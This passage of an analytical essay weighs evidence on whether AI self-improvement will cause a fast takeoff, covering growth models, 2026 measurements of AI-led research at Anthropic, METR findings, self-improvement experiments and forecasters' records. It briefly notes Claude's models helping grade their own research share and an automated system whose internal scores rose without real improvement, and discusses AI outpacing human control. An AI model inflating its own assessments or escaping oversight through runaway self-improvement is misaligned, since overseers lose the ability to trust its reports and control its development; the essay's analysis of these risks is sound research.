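Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two, in which labour can partly replace computing power. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research, *r* falls to a third of its original value. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 drop to between 0.4 and 0.6, and an explosion would need an original *r* above 3. This correction is larger than the differences between their estimates, so how they treat computing power matters more than which measure of research they use.

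### How short can a generation be?

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as if every advance instantly made the researchers better. But somebody has to design, train and test the next system first. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows how much the outcome depends on it.

He uses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which adds up to infinitely many doublings in four years. But if each new generation of computers takes at least, say, a month to develop, only a finite number fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each generation gains.

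Ord proves that growth reaches infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they do, adding the same fixed amount of improvement in every generation is enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink that far, so he expects any explosion to be faster than exponential for a while without approaching infinity. Growth would speed up as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter, settle into a fast exponential when they can get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling.

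Training is probably the slowest part of the loop. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more. With four generations a year, each system would have to be about 5.6 times as capable as the last for capability to rise a thousandfold within the year. Companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

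A minimum generation time is a strong objection to Bostrom's curve but a weaker one to a fast takeoff. Ord himself warns that if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

He also finds that measurements can't establish whether growth will continue to infinity, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of improvement. A period of growth that looks explosive may be followed by one that does not. Returns above 1 today are therefore some evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and returns below 1 can't rule one out. This is a mathematical version of Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, and it applies equally to sceptics who extrapolate from a period of slow growth.

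### What does a model add to the odds?

Sumpter was right that the existence of a model that predicts an explosion is almost no evidence for one. Anyone can choose a λ larger than β, and people would have published such models whether or not an explosion was coming.

A model can still change the prior probability by showing that a reason for a low prior was mistaken. Suppose someone is 90% sure that diminishing returns make a fast takeoff impossible, and would otherwise give it a 10% chance, so their prior is 1%. They then learn that diminishing returns are compatible with accelerating growth, and that chips had an *r* of about 5 even as ideas for improving them were getting much harder to find. If this lowers their 90% confidence to 50%, their prior rises to 5%. They have corrected an error in their reasoning without observing anything new about AI. They can make this correction only once,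 and it wouldn't raise the prior of someone who thought a fast takeoff unlikely because of a shortage of computing power.

Estimates of *r* are evidence, and we can roughly calculate how strong they are. The newest estimate is 1.07. If we treat its interval as ordinary measurement error on a logarithmic scale, that estimate is only about 1.1 times as probable with a true *r* of 1.25 as with a true *r* of 0.83. A Bayes factor of 1.1 would raise a 10% probability to about 11%. The estimate therefore barely helps us decide between the two values, even though they lead to very different futures. Fermi also had to distinguish values just above 1 from values just below it, and he could because his measurements were accurate to a small fraction of a percent.

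The fact that 49% of the simulations end in an explosion also doesn't mean that a fast takeoff has a 49% chance of happening. Someone who saw an even chance that a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion would have to cut the figure to about 25%. Even that would not be the chance of a fast takeoff, because the simulations test whether growth eventually accelerates, and the acceleration could begin slowly and take much longer than a year to become dramatic.

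Better measurements could make the models much stronger evidence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate at which software becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover, or checking whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. The second experiment would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two models, but at full scale it requires a training run as large as the industry's biggest, which very few organisations can afford.

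## What has been observed, and how far does it shift the odds?

The models of self-improvement disagree mainly because nobody knows the right values for their inputs, so better evidence has to come from watching AI do research. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude came to write more than 90% of the company's code, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems, and outside evaluators estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. We would expect all of this before a fast takeoff, but we would also expect much of it under steadier progress, in which AI takes over more and more research without capability ever rising by orders of magnitude within a year. How far each observation shifts the odds depends on its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the observation is under a fast takeoff than under steadier progress.

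### More code than progress

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research did not necessarily speed up by the same factor. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little.

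Two studies of programmers measured what the extra code leads to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They proposed twice as many code changes each, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That is a real gain, but more proposed changes may not mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured finished software too. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

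If AI speeds up coding but the other steps in a process take as long as before, the whole process speeds up by less. Suppose coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast. Coding must then have taken a little over a third of the original time, so even instant coding would make the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast.

The gap between code and releases is only slight evidence against a fast takeoff. A takeoff could easily begin this way, with AI speeding up coding first and the other steps later. Downloads also depend on whether people want more software, which has little to do with how fast AI research can go.

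### How much of the research does Claude lead?

AI's share of research is a more relevant figure than its share of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the research share, along with how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

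Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so Claude was in effect helping to grade itself. If the models are consistently too generous, the true share is lower than 26%, but it may still have risen steeply. If they became more generous between February and August, part of the measured rise did not happen. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, which should help.

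Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not imply very fast progress. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The figure's rise within six months is more impressive than the figure itself.

### An update worked through

Suppose someone gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance before learning that AI leads a quarter of the research at a major company. They considered two other futures equally likely, one where the automation of AI research stalls early and one where AI automates most of the research and progress stays fairly steady. The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

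| Future | Probability before | Chance of seeing AI lead a quarter of research by now | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation stalls early | 45% | 30% | 21% |
| Automation with steadier progress | 45% | 90% | 64% |
| Fast takeoff | 10% | 90% | 14% |

If no fast takeoff is coming, the chance of the observation is the average of 30% and 90%, which is 60%. The Bayes factor is therefore 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. This raises the odds of a fast takeoff from 1:9 to 1:6, a probability of just over 14%.

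The same observation raises the probability that AI will automate most AI research from 55% to 79%. It is good evidence for the automation claim but weak evidence for the fast takeoff claim, because it doesn't distinguish between the last two rows. Even if it had ruled out the first row, the probability of a fast takeoff would have risen only to 18%.

Evidence that had a 60% chance of appearing without a fast takeoff can't have a Bayes factor above 1.67, even if a fast takeoff was certain to produce it. Six independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5, would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 10% to above 50%. But Claude's share of the code, its share of the research and the solved mathematical problems are not independent, because all three result from better models.

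### Has progress itself sped up?

Evidence that progress is accelerating could better distinguish a fast takeoff from automation without one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for such evidence at Anthropic, with access to internal training metrics, test results from unreleased models and staff interviews. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

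This happened sooner than Anthropic had expected. Earlier in the year, the company estimated that AI would have to boost productivity about ten times as much as it did then before the overall pace of progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that the pace would double once AI made research labour about five times as fast. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict that, because it compares the present with an earlier period and so includes improvements people would have made without AI. If AI caused just over half of the increase, it raised the pace to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

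Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. A single jump would be weak evidence of a takeoff, because it might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a company can't keep up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd makes this point about one strong result.

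METR's findings changed Tom Davidson's mind about automation more than about an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he says that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in computing power has not. If a shortage of chips strictly limited research, the extra labour should have made little difference, yet progress roughly doubled. He thinks this rules out the most severe bottlenecks but not those that appear later.

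In the formula that caps progress at about 30 times today's pace, progress doubles when research labour grows about 4.5-fold, so a doubling is very little evidence about whether the cap exists. Davidson also expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if it never sets off an explosion, so we could see a twofold speed-up with or without one.

This observation probably doesn't fit both hypotheses equally well. If we give it an 80% chance of appearing by now when a fast takeoff is coming and a 40% chance otherwise, its Bayes factor is 2. Combined with the earlier factor of 1.5, that would raise a 10% probability of a fast takeoff to 25%. That figure is too high if AI's growing share of the research caused the speed-up, because the two observations then overlap. If they overlap completely, the combined factor is only 2, and the probability rises to 18%. A starting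 probability of 2% would rise to between 4% and 6%, depending on the overlap.

### Longer tasks, noisier measurements

METR's best-known measurement is an AI model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR rates each one by how long a human expert needs for it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, and the time horizon's doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to about four.

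The doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. This could mean that progress is continuing to accelerate, or that it has moved once from one steady rate to a faster one. Companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. A new method can speed up progress once without speeding it up again. In a fast takeoff, the doubling time would have to keep falling.

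The measurements are too noisy to show whether AI progress is accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That implies a doubling in about two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no improvement, and the high end would mean a doubling about every three weeks. Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to complete them.

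METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warn that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This progress is impressive, but it is not a sign of runaway growth.

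One experiment avoids some of the problems with long tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, and the score was easy to measure. Repeating the experiment with each new model could show whether the gain from one model to the next is growing.

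### A wave of solved problems

The most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics. A LessWrong post by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. A machine might find counterexamples by searching through huge numbers of cases, but these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

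In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods give is extremely hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have already done, so anyone who doubted a takeoff for that reason should change their mind.

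A jump in the number of open problems that AI solves is much stronger evidence that AI is improving than that its improvement is accelerating. Open problems form a backlog, and if many of them are about equally difficult, an AI that improves steadily will solve almost none for years and then a large number within months, once it is good enough.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to detect it reliably.

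### Work that is hard to check

AI research includes a lot of work that no program can grade, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

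METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and similarly considered it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Claude's judgment is also improving, at least by one of Anthropic's measures. The company compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult decision points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test tracks agreement with a researcher, which is easier to measure than whether the choice was right, and two results are weak evidence of a trend.

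If AI systems' judgment remains well behind their coding, people will have to keep choosing directions and checking results, which will limit the pace of progress. We should expect this lag if progress stays fairly steady, but we might also see it a year or two before a takeoff. The lag therefore makes a takeoff in the next few months less likely, and lowers the probability of a later one by less.

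### What happens over several generations?

None of these observations shows a complete loop, in which AI improves the AI that makes the next improvement. Researchers have built small versions of such loops, and two large surveys assess them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covered 1,250 papers and found that nearly all studied bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed standard that someone else set.

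The closest example found to a closed loop was a system called A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran all the post-training (the training after the initial large run) of a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes, tested them and selected which to keep with no human involved, though people had chosen the goal and the kinds of change it could consider. It came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were reaching record highs without any improvement on the outside measure, and changed its search in response.

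A series of better systems does not prove that each is better than the last at making improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish a system from its improver, the mechanism that proposes changes and selects the good ones. If the improver never changes, the system may get better for a while, but the process is ordinary optimisation. To test for recursion, researchers have to give the old and the revised improver the same starting system and budget, and compare what each achieves.

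Liu and colleagues describe two such tests. In one, MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second round with a revised improver and 4.9 points without the revision. After five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points. So the revised improver was better, although this comparison leaves out the resources used to revise it. But the gains shrank from round to round in both versions, whereas an explosion would require them to grow or arrive faster.

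The other test compared an AI research agent, discovered by a system called AIDE², with the original improver. After three runs each, they finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart.

Some attempts at self-improvement have been even less successful. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which instructions written by humans raised AI agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while instructions that AI models wrote for themselves made no measurable difference. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

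To improve itself, a system needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a model trained only to reproduce its own output has no way to tell, and may just become more consistent with itself. This is a good objection to the idea that a model could become superintelligent by talking to itself. It doesn't apply, as Zenil and colleagues accept, to AI systems that do research by running experiments or using proof checkers.

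The shrinking gains in these small experiments are weak evidence against a fast takeoff. They are consistent with steadier progress, but they would be likely in either case, because most of these systems revise the instructions and programs around a model without replacing the model. Chen and colleagues point out that the companies with the most advanced systems publish only part of what they do, so the absence of a published explosion-like loop is also weaker evidence than it would be in an open field.

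### What has changed since December 2025?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that the absence of self-improvement called for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". It claimed that every experiment had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, that people had come up with every major new design, and that progress had stayed on its existing trend.

The last of these claims has held up least well. METR's estimate and Epoch AI's measurements both suggest a bend in the trend, although its size is uncertain. The claim about one or two cycles is also too strong now, since MetaRSI-v1 was still improving in its fifth round, though by less each time. On new designs, Liu and colleagues describe a system that proposes and tests new algorithms for training models. A new algorithm is a smaller step than a new type of AI system, but it is part of what the paper said people always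 supplied.

The paper's argument from diminishing returns was weak from the start. It relied on yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks, however quickly the models were improving.

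Nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, open-ended AI self-improvement without human direction. This is only weak evidence against rapid self-improvement, because AI could do so little research before 2026.

### Observations that would separate the two

The best test, proposed by Davidson, is whether progress keeps accelerating while computing power stays fixed. Companies buy more chips every year, so total progress can speed up even if AI contributes nothing. With the same chips, a lasting acceleration would have to come from better software and the research that AI does.

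The growth model lets us estimate how informative this would be. In the model, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last if returns to research are high, and about 7% more if they are low. If the first doubling takes four months, the sixth would take about 2.8 months in the accelerating case and 5.7 months in the slowing one. If measurements are typically wrong by about 20%, a result of 2.8 months would be roughly 400 times as probable in the accelerating case as in the slowing one. The corresponding factor for AI's share of the research is 1.5. But we would have to wait almost a year and a half for the first five doublings, even if progress was accelerating.

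The table lists this and four other observations that would distinguish a fast takeoff from steadier progress.

| What to observe | If a fast takeoff is under way | If progress stays steadier |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress with computing power held fixed | Keeps rising through several doublings | Levels off or falls |
| Gains from each revised improver, with the same starting point and budget | Grow, or arrive faster, each round | Shrink, as in MetaRSI-v1 |
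| Time from one generation of models to the next | Keeps getting shorter | Stops at a minimum set by training and testing |
| Skill at work that is hard to check, such as choosing research directions | Catches up with coding | Stays well behind |
| Overall pace once AI leads nearly all the research | Climbs far above three times the old pace | Settles at two or three times the old pace |

Sceptics could get strong evidence from the last row. If AI led 90% of the research for a year and progress was only two or three times as fast as before, a fast takeoff would become much less likely.

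Most of these observations require data from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, therefore lists signs of progress within companies alongside public benchmarks. Outsiders can watch prices and revenue, as Todd suggests. He expects computing power to become more expensive if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. But it would also become more expensive if AI were simply popular, so rising prices would have a low Bayes factor.

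## How much weight do insiders and forecasters deserve?

Much of the best evidence about AI research is inside the companies that do it, so outsiders have to rely partly on what insiders tell them. Hume's tests of witnesses apply directly when a researcher reports what an unreleased model did last week. But if she predicts that an intelligence explosion will begin by 2028, we also need to know how often forecasts like hers have come true, even if she is honest and observes accurately.

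Hume's other questions need little change. We can still ask how competent the witnesses are, how many there are, what they stand to gain and whether they enjoy a marvellous story. We also need to ask whether they reached their views independently, which may matter more than anything else for forecasts about AI.

### What insiders and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

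People can consider something a severe risk without thinking it likely, so this isn't evidence of a consensus that an intelligence explosion is coming. In 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, and in 11 they mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

The sample also probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, 25 of whom took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and referrals from earlier participants. They also looked for dissenters, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus. The interviews are therefore a better guide to why researchers disagree than to how many are on each side.

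The clearest disagreement was between company researchers, most of whom saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, and academics, who more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. A former company researcher said this was because people inside the companies had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Others pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Insiders' belief in rapid progress is evidence for it if it comes from what they have seen, but if they joined because they already believed in it, they would hold the same opinion whether or not it was true.

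In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between insiders and the public. They surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the results. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of these staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected the same of their own jobs.

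A Korean-language summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists samples of 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do but differed about the future. Sacher and colleagues suspect this is because the groups have had different experiences with AI.

Those experiences could make the staff better informed or mislead them. Anthropic's employees work with some of the most advanced models, but many of them use these models for programming, which AI does unusually well. Among the staff, 59% said that AI lets them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Someone who has watched AI take over programming may overestimate how quickly it will take over other jobs, while a nurse who has hardly used it may expect too little of it.

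The survey question about a Nobel-level discovery also wasn't about a fast takeoff, since after the mathematical results of 2026, someone could expect such a discovery by 2030 from steady progress alone. According to the Korean summary, when the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for the staff was 17.1% growth in US output in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public. Growth of 17.1% would be extraordinary in peacetime, but it is well below the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive.

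A panel of outside experts and forecasters gave much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks, for no more than five times what the human labour costs. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are chosen for their outstanding forecasting records, which they earned mostly in tournaments about geopolitics, according to the panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

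These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so a typical expert gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' 25% point was 2039, which works out to about a 20% chance by then.

A fast takeoff could begin before AGI in this sense arrives, since AI might automate AI research before it can outdo the best lawyers and architects. But AI far beyond human ability at research would probably master the other professions soon after. So someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 can't consistently put the chance of a fast takeoff in the early 2030s much above 20%.

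### Who has been right so far?

The panel's late dates would deserve a lot of weight if forecasters like these had been good at predicting AI. Their record is mixed. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, using 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

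The newer panel made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. This is a little less dramatic than it sounds because, according to a note to the results, 33% meant five of 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between them.

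In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared many more forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

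The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, and he admits that he was badly wrong.

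The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the same company leaders look much worse. This small website had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

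The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger checks whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, so at his own company Amodei was wrong about the date but right about the trend. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five predictions are too few to establish much about anyone.

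This record is a good reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. It is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than the number of Todd's examples might suggest, because they are not independent successes for the optimists. As he explains, AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster pace would last. It did, so forecasts of test scores and revenue were both too low. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have looked wise during those months without understanding its causes, just as someone who always recommends buying shares does in a rising market.

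The forecast closest to a real test is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence during 2027. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. That is impressive for such an aggressive forecast. But most of what has happened so far belongs to the part of the scenario before the takeoff, and someone could predict that part well and still be wrong about the takeoff. Forecasters have shown some skill at predicting fast progress, but nobody has a record of predicting self-sustaining acceleration.

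### Hype and self-interest

Hume advised us to trust witnesses less when they stand to gain. AI companies stand to gain a lot by predicting spectacular progress. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and so have to manage investors' expectations. If a company would predict an intelligence explosion whether or not one was likely, its prediction is no evidence of how likely one is.

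But insiders have also said things that seem to go against their interests. In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers warn of "a real risk" that automated research will make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research.

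Employees at the biggest AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this request, since they aren't asking for a slowdown now. They also write that it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders take a fast takeoff seriously, but it doesn't show that they expect one.

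Companies don't usually advertise a product by asking the government for ways to hold it back, so the letter is hard to explain as simple hype. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later proposal for legislation "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. If that is what the AI companies want, warnings about their own technology could both impress investors and keep out rivals.

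The letter contains a partial reply. Its signers say competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that sincerely feared a fast takeoff would have good reason to ask for rules that bind everybody, and to keep racing until it got them. Tools for slowing the most advanced research would also restrict the largest companies first, since small startups are far from the frontier. This reply is less convincing for rules about paperwork and testing, because a large company can absorb those costs more easily than a small one.

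Sincere fear and regulatory capture can lead to the same public request, so the request is weak evidence of which is behind it. The details of a proposal are better evidence. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would prefer rules that are expensive for them and don't affect its own plans. If a company instead supports a limit on its own largest projects, with outside checks on its compliance, sincere fear becomes the more likely explanation.

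Even if Sacks is right about the motive, that is not evidence against a takeoff. If an executive would give the same warning whether or not he believed it, the warning has a Bayes factor of one, and we should leave our probability of a takeoff where it was before he spoke. His motive to exaggerate would justify lowering it only if the warning was weaker than we would have expected from someone in his position.

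The charge also fits some signers better than others. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a personal comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and calling for coordination to slow it down. This is hard to see as an advertisement for OpenAI. Many employees own shares in their companies, so they have a financial stake, but an ordinary researcher has much less influence over regulation than a chief executive.

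Hume worried that witnesses might be deceitful or deluded, and sincerity rules out only deceit. Someone can sincerely warn of an intelligence explosion, against their own interests, and still be mistaken. Hume thought that love of wonder made honest mistakes more common, and it affects audiences as well as witnesses. Earman mentions that Charles Berlitz's *The Bermuda Triangle* sold several million copies, while a careful book by Larry Kusche, which explained the disappearances case by case, never became a bestseller. An AI that redesigns itself until nobody can understand it makes a better story than one that gets steadily cheaper, so we are likely to hear more from people who predict the first, even if just as many experts predict the second.

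Earman also writes that after a few chapters of patient explanation in the same two books, readers long for a single argument that would dispose of all the nonsense at once. He thinks Hume gave in to this temptation. "It's all hype" is tempting for the same reason, because it saves the trouble of checking which claims by insiders turned out to be true.

### Are a thousand signatures a thousand witnesses?

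Mathematicians have been calculating the combined weight of several witnesses' testimony since at least 1699, when an anonymous paper on the subject, reprinted by Earman, appeared. Suppose a fast takeoff has a prior probability of one in 1,000, and four forecasters predict that it will happen. Each forecaster is right nine times in ten whether or not a takeoff is coming, so each prediction has a Bayes factor of 9.

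If the four reached their conclusions independently, we multiply the factors (9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561). The odds rise from 1:999 to 6,561:999, a probability of about 87%. But if all four are repeating the same source, we count the factor of 9 only once. The odds are then 9:999, a probability of just under 1%.

We usually don't know whether witnesses are independent. The middle row of the table shows the result if there is a 10% chance that all four relied on one source, which is also right nine times in ten, and a 90% chance that they were fully independent.

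| Where the four predictions came from | Combined Bayes factor | Probability of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent judgments | 6,561 | 87% |
| Probably independent, with a 10% chance of one shared source | 67 | 6% |
| One shared source | 9 | 0.9% |

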